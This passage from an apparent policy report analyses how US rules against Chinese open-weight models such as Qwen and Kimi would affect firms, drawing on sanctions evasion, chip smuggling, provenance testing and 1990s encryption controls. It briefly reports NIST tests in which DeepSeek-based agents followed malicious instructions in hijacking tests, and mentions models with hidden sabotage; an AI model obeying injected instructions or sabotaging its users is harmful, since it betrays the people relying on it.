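Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, is the most informative of these. In August it announced a new model built on Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had unveiled only in mid-July, just as talk of a ban resumed. Harvey had previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it moved towards a Chinese model at what looked like a bad time. Thomson Reuters announced its Qwen-based model the same month, for document review that it used to run on Claude, though it had probably begun building the model before July.

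As far as outsiders can tell, Airbnb changed how it publicly described its use of Chinese models more than it changed the use itself. In October 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). By July 2026 it was telling CNBC that its AI ran mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones was "limited" (Cheng, *China's cheap AI flood*, 2026). In November the House committees reported that Qwen models still powered an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Both accounts may be true if Airbnb uses American models for much more.

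Cloud companies had not backed away from Chinese models by late August either. Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 and wanted up to 30% of the revenue.

This evidence favours the view that firms ignore threats, but it is biased. The House committees chose companies because they used Chinese models, and a company that stops using them has no reason to announce it. Outsiders also don't see the projects that engineers never propose because the legal department would object. The Homeland Security order is also recent. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that experts expected it to influence software firms and cloud providers, but they made that prediction five days after the order.

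### A forecast by company and instrument

The table gives a rough forecast of how much of its Chinese-model use or business each group would give up within a year. "Few" means less than a tenth, "some" means between a tenth and a half, and "most" means more than half. The forecasts are judgements based on evidence about banks and software companies. They assume that the rule targets the leading Chinese developers and that the government enforces it seriously.

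| | Advisory | Procurement ban | Entity List entry | Host liability | Outright ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds | Some | Some | Some | Most | Nearly all |
| Repositories | Few | Few | Some | Few | Most |
| Routing services | Few | Few | Some | Most | Nearly all |
| Large business users | Few | Some | Some | Some | Most |
| Startups | Few | Few | Few | Some | Most |
| Universities | Few | Some | Some | Some | Most |
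| Foreign subsidiaries of US companies | Few | Few | Some | Some | Some |

Large cloud providers would respond first, because they have a lot of government business to lose and would lose little by moving customers to an American model. They would mostly withdraw the Chinese models they offer as a ready-made service. They would probably keep renting out machines on which customers run their own copies, since they don't normally inspect what customers run. The revenue-sharing deals that Moonshot wants would make them more cautious, because officials could easily find and object to regular payments to a Chinese developer.

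Repositories earn little from any one model, so they would normally be quick to remove it. GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code, then restored it after OFAC issued guidance. But publishing a file has stronger legal protection than running a service, and a repository that removed Qwen would anger many of its users. Repositories would probably close a listed developer's account but leave existing copies up. Hugging Face may become more cautious if Nvidia buys it, as Nvidia had reportedly agreed to do in August. Nvidia supports open models but also depends on BIS for its export licences.

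A routing service can only offer models that its hosts run. If most American hosts dropped Kimi, OpenRouter would have few or no hosts in the United States to send Kimi requests to, even if its own lawyers thought it could keep offering the model. It might send the requests to hosts abroad instead, but some customers would refuse that because of where their data would go.

Among business users, exposure to the government matters more than size. A company with large federal contracts faces the same choice over Qwen as the engineering company did over Claude, and even a small chance of losing the contracts could be reason enough to stop using Qwen. DoorDash has no obvious exposure of this kind. It told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, so it could switch easily but can also safely wait until a rule arrives.

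For a startup like Lindy, the saving from using a Chinese model may decide whether its product is profitable. The size of a penalty matters less, because a startup worth $10 million can't lose more than that. If it saves $1 million a year, it would stop using the model only if it saw more than a 10% yearly chance of being ruined. Its customers are more likely to make it switch. A bank or a defence contractor may ask every software supplier to confirm that its product contains no Chinese model, and a startup that wants the sale will replace the model even if no rule requires it. Loan agreements that forbid lawful business with sanctions targets work the same way.

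Universities would respond unevenly. A university earns nothing when a researcher downloads Qwen, so a cautious compliance office loses nothing by refusing permission, much as a bank loses little by turning away a small charity as a customer. Research groups with federal grants would probably be the most careful.

American law would usually not bind an American company's foreign subsidiary, but many corporate groups keep one list of approved software for all their offices. If the parent took Qwen off the list, its Irish subsidiary would lose it too, just as foreign staff of global banks follow American screening lists. In the German bank data, however, affiliates abroad often kept lending when their parents stopped. Subsidiaries with their own technical staff and local customers would be most likely to keep the models, particularly if the ban applied only inside the United States. Companies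 with no American parent or customers would mostly keep using them.

### Why the instruments would differ

The September advisory is a partial test of the first column. It named the developers and accused them of wrongdoing, but its subject was distillation and it did not tell companies to stop using the models. Chinese models still held the top three places on OpenRouter the next month. An advisory that warned of a specific fault, such as a hidden way into a customer's system, would probably have more effect, because a company's customers could blame it for ignoring the warning if an attack followed. Axios reported officials' plans to emphasise such risks.

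Procurement rules already cover part of the market. The Pentagon bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, according to Cotton, who wants to extend the ban to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reported that since 30 June the department has also been unable to contract directly with Alibaba, one of 188 Chinese firms on its list of military companies. Alibaba denies military ties. The ban on direct contracts does not by itself stop contractors from using Alibaba's free Qwen weights, but they have little to gain by relying on that distinction.

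Two proposals, neither of them law in mid-October, would go much further. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would stop the government from buying software built on restricted Chinese models (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would have the Pentagon prohibit models from ten developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, along with models "substantially derived" from them. Cursor would probably fall under both, and Cotton says that large defence contractors use it to write software for the Pentagon. A company like Anysphere would then have to maintain two versions of its product or offer everyone one version without Kimi. A single version is usually simpler to maintain, so its civilian customers could lose the Chinese model as well.

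The forecast for an Entity List entry relies mainly on the case of Zhipu, which is already listed. American developers still use its GLM models, which PixelMind AI counts among the three families behind most of the growth in Chinese models on OpenRouter. In August, Zhipu revealed that it had made a popular anonymous model and announced the model's prices for general use. A listing evidently doesn't end use of a developer's models. Listing Alibaba or DeepSeek could still cause more withdrawal than Zhipu's entry did, because more large companies use their models and an entry during a political campaign against Chinese AI would look like a first step towards a ban.

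Host liability is the rule whose effects depend most on its details, as the worked example shows. It would also encourage companies that now rely on hosts to run the models themselves, if they have the staff.

An outright ban would have the largest effect, but most of it would be F, since the activity would be illegal. The lawful activity that firms abandoned would be close to what the ban covers, such as using American models that a developer had trained partly on Chinese models' answers, or research on how Chinese models behave. DoorDash's answers suggest that most companies that wanted to obey could do so within months. Western companies needed much longer to sell Russian subsidiaries, so the 8.5% that had sold or closed one after nine months would be far too low a forecast of compliance with a ban.

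### The cost of finding and replacing the models

To comply, a company first has to find its Chinese models. TechRepublic advises companies to inventory base models, retrained versions and adapters (small add-on files that modify a model) in development, testing and live use. It also advises recording each one's source, version, licence, hosting location, owner and hash (a short code computed from the file that identifies an exact copy). A company can use a hash to identify an unchanged copy of Qwen immediately, but retraining changes the hash, so the company can't use it to trace a retrained model back to Qwen.

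No published estimate gives the total cost of this work, but DoorDash's answers allow a rough one. It said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Two engineers who each cost $250,000 a year would cost $250,000 over that time. If the other 24 families each took two days of an engineer's time at $1,000 a day, they would add $48,000, for a total of about $300,000 before testing, legal advice and the higher price of the new models. DoorDash can easily afford this. For a startup with ten engineers and one product built on Qwen, the same work on an embedded model would take a tenth of a year's engineering time.

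Tracing the models inside products a firm buys is harder. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Anysphere's customers learned Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Before then, a customer that wanted to avoid Chinese models would have had to ask Anysphere and trust its answer. The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models behind a product, and a standard for tracing where those models came from.

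Much of the cost of tracing a model's origins depends on who does it. If 10,000 customers each spend ten hours at $100 an hour investigating one product, they spend $10 million. If the supplier spends $100,000 documenting it once, every customer can rely on the same document. But the supplier then bears the risk of a wrong statement, and it may not know the model's full history. A small software firm might have retrained someone else's merger of several models, one of them Chinese. Under Section 1651, distillation would also count as derivation, so the firm might need to know which models' outputs were in the training data. Firms that can't be sure are likely to avoid any model with an unclear history, including some American ones.

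Customers and small suppliers would probably bear most of the cost of replacing Chinese models. When Congress required carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, it funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. A company that had to replace Qwen would pay for the work itself unless Congress funded a similar programme.

### The case for a rule and the case against

The chairmen of the two House committees base their case on the experience with Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost far more than avoiding it would have. The chairmen expect Chinese AI to follow the same path. They say that state support lets Chinese developers sell at a loss, that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and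 that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. They also cite security risks.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Alibaba can't take back a downloaded copy of Qwen, so a company that has one depends on China only for better versions. DoorDash's answer that it could replace most of its models almost immediately also suggests that few users are locked in yet. Supporters can reply that the embedded model, which would take six months to replace, will be more typical as companies build more on these models.

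Cotton also argues that if the government refuses to buy anything that contains Chinese models, it sends American developers a "demand signal" to produce alternatives. On this view, companies giving up lawful uses of Chinese models is a benefit, because their money goes to American developers.

Startups fear higher costs, so they see the same abandoned use as a loss. In July, 179 founders and companies in the Little Tech Association asked the White House for safeguards against specific risks instead of broad restrictions. Even the chairmen accepted part of the startups' case in their July letter to DoorDash, acknowledging that companies may choose Chinese models for their capability, lower cost and ease of customisation (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

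Companies that make open models or profit from them joined the opposition. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed a letter on 24 July in which they argued that downloadable models support research and competition and give users control over their data. Their opposition is more credible because a ban on Chinese models would remove some of their strongest competitors. But Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models of any origin, and several signatories may fear that a rule on Chinese weights would later extend to their own models.

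Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban, which would probably bring his company customers. He favoured leaving lower-risk open models available and requiring stronger evaluations of any that could cause serious harm. He also wanted tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. A rule based on capability would apply to American open models as well as Chinese ones, and would probably still allow much of the routine customer service work for which Airbnb uses Qwen.

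The two sides disagree most about how soon there will be a good American substitute. Reflection AI, an American startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model in October. If models like it catch up with Kimi and Qwen on quality and price, companies will save less by using Chinese models and will drop them with little or no pressure. Otherwise, a rule strong enough to make companies drop Chinese models will also raise their costs, and the companies with the least money will have the strongest reason to secretly keep a copy.

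## Finding the ways around the rule

A startup that secretly keeps its copy of Qwen adds to E, the forbidden activity that continues through evasion. Nobody can count such copies, especially before a rule exists. But people have long evaded sanctions, and customs records give some idea of how much trade this involves.

### Routes known from sanctions

The simplest way to hide a buyer is to use a front company, which buys on behalf of someone the seller would refuse. ZTE, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, used other companies to hide its part in sending American equipment to Iran, and pleaded guilty in 2017. Checking the sanctions lists doesn't help, because the front company isn't on them. The seller has to notice that something about the order is odd. The Wisconsin Project (2023), a research group on arms proliferation, drew warning signs from ten American enforcement cases, including signs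 in the customer's structure, the destination, the logistics and the claimed use.

Goods can also reach a sanctioned country through one that has imposed no sanctions. *Under the Radar* (2023) describes how neighbours including Georgia and Kazakhstan helped Russia keep importing. If banks refuse to handle the payment, it needs another route. In 2012 and 2013 Iran could not easily bring home the money Turkey owed it for gas, so a trader, Reza Zarrab, used money held at a Turkish state bank to buy gold, and couriers carried it out of Turkey.

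Getting around sanctions is easier where a government gains from the trade. India declined to join the sanctions on Russia and then bought more Russian crude than before, at a discount (*Bystander on the Fence*, 2026). About 90% of Iran's crude exports reach China after tankers transfer the oil at sea and traders relabel it as Malaysian. China's recorded imports from Malaysia rose from 0.2 million barrels a day in 2019 to 1.1 million in 2023, more than Malaysia produces (*Economic Power in International Trade*, 2026). Chinese officials could detect the relabelling from their own statistics, but they have no reason to stop it.

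### How much gets through

Economists can measure some diversion because a shipment should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's records. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov compared these records for the period after the invasion of Ukraine. Exports from the European Union and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had risen far above their usual level, but about half of these abnormal exports never appeared in the importing countries' records. Lorries bound for Central Asia usually cross Russia, so many of the goods probably stopped there. Careless paperwork would not explain why the gaps were 30 to 50% more common in product groups under sanctions.

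*The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025) also estimates how much of the lost trade the detours replaced. If direct European sales of a certain pump to Russia fall by €100 million and abnormal sales through neighbouring countries rise by €55 million, the pump's substitution ratio is 55%. The paper puts the ratio below 10% for the sanctions as a whole but above 50% for many products. Goods that reached Russia despite the sanctions also became much more expensive.

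The low average is less reassuring if the products with high ratios are the ones the sanctions were mainly meant to stop. Scheckenhofer et al. (2025) found that after the war began, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan were 8 percentage points more likely than neutral countries to re-export military goods to Russia. They could test only those three countries with the data they had.

Crude oil is at the other extreme. In the year after the EU's embargo and the G7's price cap, Russia's seaborne crude exports to the countries behind these measures fell by about 91%, while exports to other buyers rose enough to leave the total almost unchanged. Much of this redirected trade was lawful, since India had never agreed to stop buying. *Economic Power in International Trade* puts the share of barred trade that a target can't recover at 5 to 10% for crude and 50 to 80% for machinery and specialised inputs,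 though it did not estimate the machinery figure directly. Any refinery that handles a given grade of crude can use it, whereas a machine tool needs its maker's parts and engineers.

Weights are even easier to divert than oil, because a copy of Qwen from a server in Vietnam is identical to one from Hugging Face, and the supplier still has the original. The figures for oil are therefore a better guide than the average of under 10% for users determined to keep a model.

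### Chips smuggled and chips rented

AI chips ought to be easier to control, because they are physical objects and one company, Nvidia, makes most of the best ones. Smugglers have still moved a great many. In November the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said the administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. In another case, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* that Singapore had brought further charges against four people and charged four companies over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The charges are for fraud and money laundering, not for breaking American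 export rules.

A Chinese company could also use chips abroad without importing them. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, intending to build models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Renting chips this way was generally lawful until BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access.

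Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the current scandal, rented out chips on a large scale, and Alibaba was one of its customers. Bloomberg counted about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records of Megaspeed's imports from 2023 to November 2025, according to Thairath Online. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that investigators became interested partly because Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold.

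The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 more of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The figure Nvidia had given American officials for chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was also 50,000 too low. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes both findings to Bloomberg. Nvidia said in late 2025 that its checks had found everything in place, but two of the eight data centre operators it said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware.

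No authority has publicly established that the chips went to China. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List for a "significant risk" of diversion, but it did not say in the rule that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for understating her role, and the government barred her from returning (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Singapore is still investigating the company. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

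Investigators had customs records, a manufacturer that could demand sales data from its partners, and buildings they could enter, yet after two years they still had not said publicly where all the hardware was. An investigator tracing a model file would have none of these advantages.

### Four ways to keep a forbidden model

Suppose the United States banned the use of Qwen and Kimi. Users who wanted to keep them would have four main routes.

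| Route | Most likely users | Cost | What an enforcer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from a foreign or peer-to-peer site | Developers, researchers, hobbyists | Almost nothing | The download, if someone monitors the network |
| Private hosting | Companies with their own engineers | From a laptop to several hundred thousand dollars | Very little without a search or an informant |
| Foreign service over the internet | Startups, individuals | Roughly the price before the ban | Payments and traffic, unless an intermediary hides them |
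| Derived model under another name | Software suppliers and their customers | Retraining, or just a new label | The product, but not what it is built on |

Even the largest open models are easy to copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. At four bits each, the file would be

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

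A connection of one gigabit a second could download the model's weights in just over three hours, and they fit on a portable drive. Meta gave researchers its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later somebody put the weights on BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network. Meta asked websites to remove links, but the copies kept circulating.

Running the largest models costs much more than copying them. Megaspeed's November shipment averaged about $45,000 a chip. Each GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 would need at least five, and in practice probably an eight-chip server costing about $360,000. A company could also rent the same chips from a cloud provider. Small versions of Qwen, by contrast, run on an ordinary laptop. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. The chips needed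 for the largest models are one such point, but there is no comparable point for small models.

Private hosting is hard to detect from outside a company, but many insiders know about it. A large company would have to hide it from auditors and insurers, and any engineer who left on bad terms could report it. Few would take that risk to save money on an AI customer service agent. A startup with five employees could keep the secret more easily, and it has more reason to try because AI makes up a larger share of its costs.

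A firm doesn't need its own hardware or expertise to use a model hosted abroad. An American startup could send its requests to a host in Singapore and pay by card. The government could order banks to refuse the payments and internet providers to block the host's addresses, but the startup could use a VPN, a service that hides where traffic comes from and goes to, or buy from a reseller that doesn't name its models. The startup's data would leave the country, which wouldn't happen if it used a copy hosted in the United States.

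The host's government may not want to help. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost it without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI developer to keep open-weight models as a hedge against this, though they add that the hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume. A government that regards Kimi as insurance would be in much the same position as India with Russian oil. It would have a cheap supply and no reason to give it up at Washington's request.

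### Kimi under another name

Derived models are the route most like selling Iranian oil with Malaysian papers, except that relabelling a model is usually lawful today and often isn't meant to deceive. The developer who traced Composer 2 to Kimi found Kimi's name in an identifier that Cursor received from its server. If the identifier had been a random number, outsiders might still not know which model Composer 2 was built on. Anysphere then confirmed the link, and an employee said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model had gone into the base. By that measure, Composer 2 is mostly Anysphere's work, but it still depends on a Chinese model.

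Cognition, another maker of coding tools, said only that it built its SWE-1.5 model on an open-source model. Some users inferred from the model's answers that the base was Zhipu's GLM. Such answers are weak evidence, because a model can learn another model's name from its training data. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT.

Published tests are more reliable. A tester who has both models' weights can compare them, because retraining tends to leave most of the numbers near their starting values. Outsiders testing a product like Cursor can only compare answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena gave the same prompts to pairs of models and counted how often both chose the same next token. A derived model should agree with its parent more often than unrelated models do. On more than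 600 models, the test found 80 to 90% of the derived ones, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size.

How far an enforcer can trust such a test depends on how common the forbidden models are. Suppose officials test 1,000 products, 200 of them built on Qwen. The test catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others, which makes

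170 correct flags and 16 false ones

so 91% of the flags are right. If only 20 of the products are built on Qwen, the same test gives 17 correct flags and about 20 false ones, and more than half of the accusations are wrong.

South Korea has already had a dispute of this kind, in a government contest to develop home-grown models. In January 2026 the head of a startup accused a contestant, Upstage, of deriving its model from GLM, because a small group of parameters was almost identical in both. Separately trained models can have very similar values in that group. Upstage opened its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised. Another contestant, Naver, did use a component of Qwen to process images, and the government eliminated Naver from the contest.

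Products are harder to test than bare models. A supplier can add hidden instructions that change the answers, or send different requests to different models. A model distilled from Qwen may have learned Qwen's habits without containing any of its weights, so comparing weights would find nothing, and comparing answers might or might not reveal the link. Investigators can use tests to decide which companies to look at, but they would usually need a company's training records to prove where a model came from.

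### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have tried before to control software that anyone could copy. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could generally export only products with weak keys, typically of 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. Products for the US market could use 128-bit keys.

The people most determined to spread strong encryption got round the rules quickly. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published a later version's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

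Large companies obeyed. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with strong encryption in the United States and a weaker one abroad. Americans had to show that they were in the United States to download the strong version, so many settled for the weak one, giving up software they could lawfully use because of a rule aimed at foreigners. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the weak version's encryption on a sample message in eight days, mostly with idle computers.

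The US government gave up most of its controls on exporting encryption in January 2000. By then foreign encryption products were widely available, and researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 from 35 countries in 1999. American companies complained that they were losing sales, and online shops needed strong encryption. A federal appeals panel had also held that licensing the export of source code violated the First Amendment, though the full court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case. Under the new rules, companies could export mass-market products of any key length after a review, and programmers could publish source code after notifying the government.

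The encryption precedent applies best to small models and copies already in circulation, and less well to future large models. Foreign programmers could write their own encryption because the mathematics was public, but a user denied the next Kimi can't write an equivalent. Encryption also ran on any personal computer, which large models don't. The encryption controls were meant to keep American products from foreigners, whereas a ban on Chinese models would try to stop Americans from using something foreigners give away. The American companies that obeyed the controls in the 1990s would be the main users covered by such a ban, which supports the view that it would work on businesses.

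The controls also had effects long after they ended. Many browsers and servers still supported the old export-grade encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could force secure connections to use it. Similarly, *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) reports that companies regularly keep sanctions restrictions in place after governments have lifted them.

### Why careful firms leave and evaders stay

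A rule can cause overcompliance and evasion at once because some firms have more to lose than others. Suppose 1,000 American companies use Qwen through hosts, and a new rule bars 100 of them. Half of the barred companies obey. The large hosts drop the model to be safe, and 700 of the 900 lawful users switch to an American one. That leaves 200 lawful users and 50 forbidden ones. Forbidden users now make up 20% of the market, up from 10%, even though their number has halved.

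Those 250 also depend on the hosts that worry least about the rule. Small Chinese banks likewise kept taking Russian payments after the large ones stopped. Careful hosts keep records, answer officials' questions and report suspicious customers, so an enforcer loses its best sources when they leave. Tech Policy Press published a similar warning that broad export controls on models may push activity into other jurisdictions and leave officials knowing less about where the models go.

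Overcompliance can also lead lawful users to hide what they do. If a university's compliance office won't let a researcher use Qwen, she may download it at home from a foreign site, even though no law forbids her from using it. To an outside observer, her download looks the same as a water company's illegal one.

Evasion in turn makes careful firms more cautious. Each discovered front company raises their estimate of the chance that an ordinary-looking customer is a forbidden one. Megaspeed's largest landlord has already dropped it as a tenant, and any data centre operator in Malaysia with Chinese customers now has reason to expect more questions from its suppliers and lenders. Heavier penalties would not necessarily stop the evasion, since the firms most willing to evade often have little to lose.

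## Drafting the rule so that firms stop where it stops

The drafter of a rule can't change what a host earns from Qwen (m in the decision rule), but has a good deal of control over what the host spends on checking customers (c), how often a forbidden customer gets through anyway (p) and what the host then loses (F).

### A list or a test, origin or capability

If Congress wanted to keep certain Chinese models out of power grids, water systems and banks, it could name the models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, or cover every model that fits a description, such as one made by a company under Chinese control. A host can check a list in minutes, but the list goes out of date whenever Moonshot releases a new model. With a description, the host has to pay a lawyer to find out who controls each developer, and a cautious host may drop every doubtful model instead.

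The law could combine the two by setting out the general test, having a government office apply it, and holding hosts responsible only for models the office has listed. The government then pays to settle the doubtful cases. Mayer Brown suggests something similar for American models. It says that once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could publish a control in a holding category of its control list, so that all developers would know the threshold. In June only Anthropic received a letter, and other developers had to guess where the threshold was.

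The test could be based on where a model came from or on what it does. Origin is easy to establish for an unmodified copy of Qwen but hard for a retrained one, and it is a rough guide to danger. The US standards agency NIST tested DeepSeek's models and found that agents running on the most secure of them were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions in hijacking tests than agents running on American reference models. The model also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, TechRepublic reported. These results apply to the versions NIST tested. A rule based on such tests would treat American models with the same faults equally, and a Chinese developer could get its model off the list by fixing them.

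Measured tests have their own weaknesses. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model after it passes. A model with hidden sabotage might also score well, so a government that mainly fears sabotage has a better reason to restrict models by origin. If the fear is that conversations will reach China, the server's location is a more useful test than either.

Whichever test the drafter picks, a firm should be able to apply it with information it already has. The June order depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic did not know. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, called the result "tantamount to a blanket ban" in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. He wants Congress to replace such improvised orders with a legislated framework.

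### Fault, caps and notice

Strict liability makes enforcement easier, because officials need only show that a forbidden customer got the model. But it would leave even careful hosts open to penalties, as it does careful banks. Under a fault standard, a host would be liable only if it knew or should have known about the breach.

OFAC came close to a fault standard for aid payments in December 2022. Verdier quotes its guidance that banks may "reasonably rely upon the information available to them" in ordinary business, unless they know or have reason to know that a payment falls outside the licence. BIS's November rule similarly depends on what a seller knows at the time of the transaction. Under this standard, a host may avoid asking its customers questions, so a drafter who chooses it also needs to state which questions the host must ask.

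As the earlier example showed, a cap on liability can keep large hosts in the market, but a fixed cap that a large host can bear may still ruin a small one. A cap of, say, twice the host's yearly revenue from the listed models would scale with its size. The cap should not apply to deliberate breaches. If the authorities discover one breach in ten, a penalty of twice revenue costs a dishonest host 20% of revenue on average, which a host with a 20% profit margin could treat as a business expense.

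Notice gives firms time to work out which customers a rule covers instead of dropping them all. In January 2024 the US government announced sanctions on the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, but delayed them for 30 days so that aid agencies and their suppliers could prepare. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre, 2024) reports that those involved thought the delay critical, though nobody appears to have measured its effect. Notice also makes it easier for a government to change its mind. BIS's 2025 framework on chips and model weights took effect in January, but most firms had until 15 May to comply, as described in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (Hogan Lovells, 2025). BIS gave up enforcing the framework in May.

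The usual objection to a wind-down period, that evaders use it to stock up, matters less for open weights, because a determined user can copy them in an afternoon and probably already has. A host could refuse new forbidden customers from the first day and give existing ones up to six months, DoorDash's longest estimate for replacing a model.

Ending a rule also takes careful drafting. The 2025 framework had moved an older licence requirement, for chips going to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, into a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). About a year later, BIS confirmed that it had not (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In the meantime, exporters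 who relied on the announcement could have broken the law, and those who doubted it could have turned away lawful buyers.

### Who has to check, and how far back

The most demanding approach makes one firm responsible for everyone after it in the supply chain. Under a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an applicant for certain chip export licences must list any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are. The buyer must screen its customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. These checks may be reasonable for a shipment worth millions of dollars, but a host that earns $250 a year from a customer could not afford anything like them.

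Each firm could instead check only its own customers. The host would ask the software firm what it does, and the software firm would ask the water company. The rule should also state what no firm has to check. American bank regulators did this in 2021, when they revised their examiners' manual and made clear that banks need not collect information on a charity's individual donors or the people it helps, according to Charity & Security Network's *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force*.

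If the rule covers models derived from a controlled model, a practical limit is to include only those built from its weights, because a supplier may be unable to trace distillation. The rule should also not apply to past service, because BIS's disputed claims about earlier rentals of computing power gave data centre operators a reason to worry about former customers.

### What governments tried with sanctions

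OFAC's main remedy is the general licence, which lets anyone carry out a specified type of transaction without applying for permission. The time OFAC takes to issue these licences varies greatly. Smith and Poplin note that it issued licences for Covid-related work 15 months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, but took only three days after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria. Even a prompt exemption may take years to change behaviour. One aid organisation told Debarre that a 2010 exemption for Somalia had only recently had the intended effect.

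After a confused start in 2022, Treasury officials also met banks' compliance teams to explain which Russian transactions remained lawful. By November wheat exports were approaching normal levels and food prices had fallen to a nine-month low. Smith and Poplin take this as a sign that the meetings worked, but Ukraine had also resumed shipping grain that summer, which would have lowered prices anyway.

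Companies most want comfort letters, in which officials assure a firm that they will not pursue it over a particular transaction. OFAC has been reluctant to write them, although no statute prevents it. Smith knows the practice from leading some of the Treasury's meetings with banks, but he has since joined a law firm, and his clients would benefit from more letters. Each letter helps only the firm that receives it.

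The UN Security Council tried a broader remedy in December 2022. Resolution 2664 exempts aid by specified types of organisation from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions, and describes the payments as "permitted and not a violation". The Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organisation, said banks investigated its payments 40% less often in the following months. In Yemen, another organisation got a blocked payment released by explaining the exemption to the bank's compliance chief.

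The improvement did not last. By November 2023 the Norwegian Refugee Council was reporting a 300% rise in de-risking. If both figures measure the same thing, 100 investigations would have fallen to 60 and then risen to 240. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the rise to new outbreaks of conflict. Debarre also blames some correspondent banks. The exemption had not changed, so the banks were evidently responding to something else.

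Because opponents feared that armed groups would exploit the exemption, the Council limited it to two years for sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida. Neither aid organisations nor UN sanctions experts reported any resulting diversion of aid. That is reassuring, though aid organisations had little reason to look for it. The time limit discouraged banks from rewriting their procedures. The Council removed the limit in December 2024, but banks still apply the exemption inconsistently, according to research summarised in Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Security Council Adopts Humanitarian Carve-Out*.

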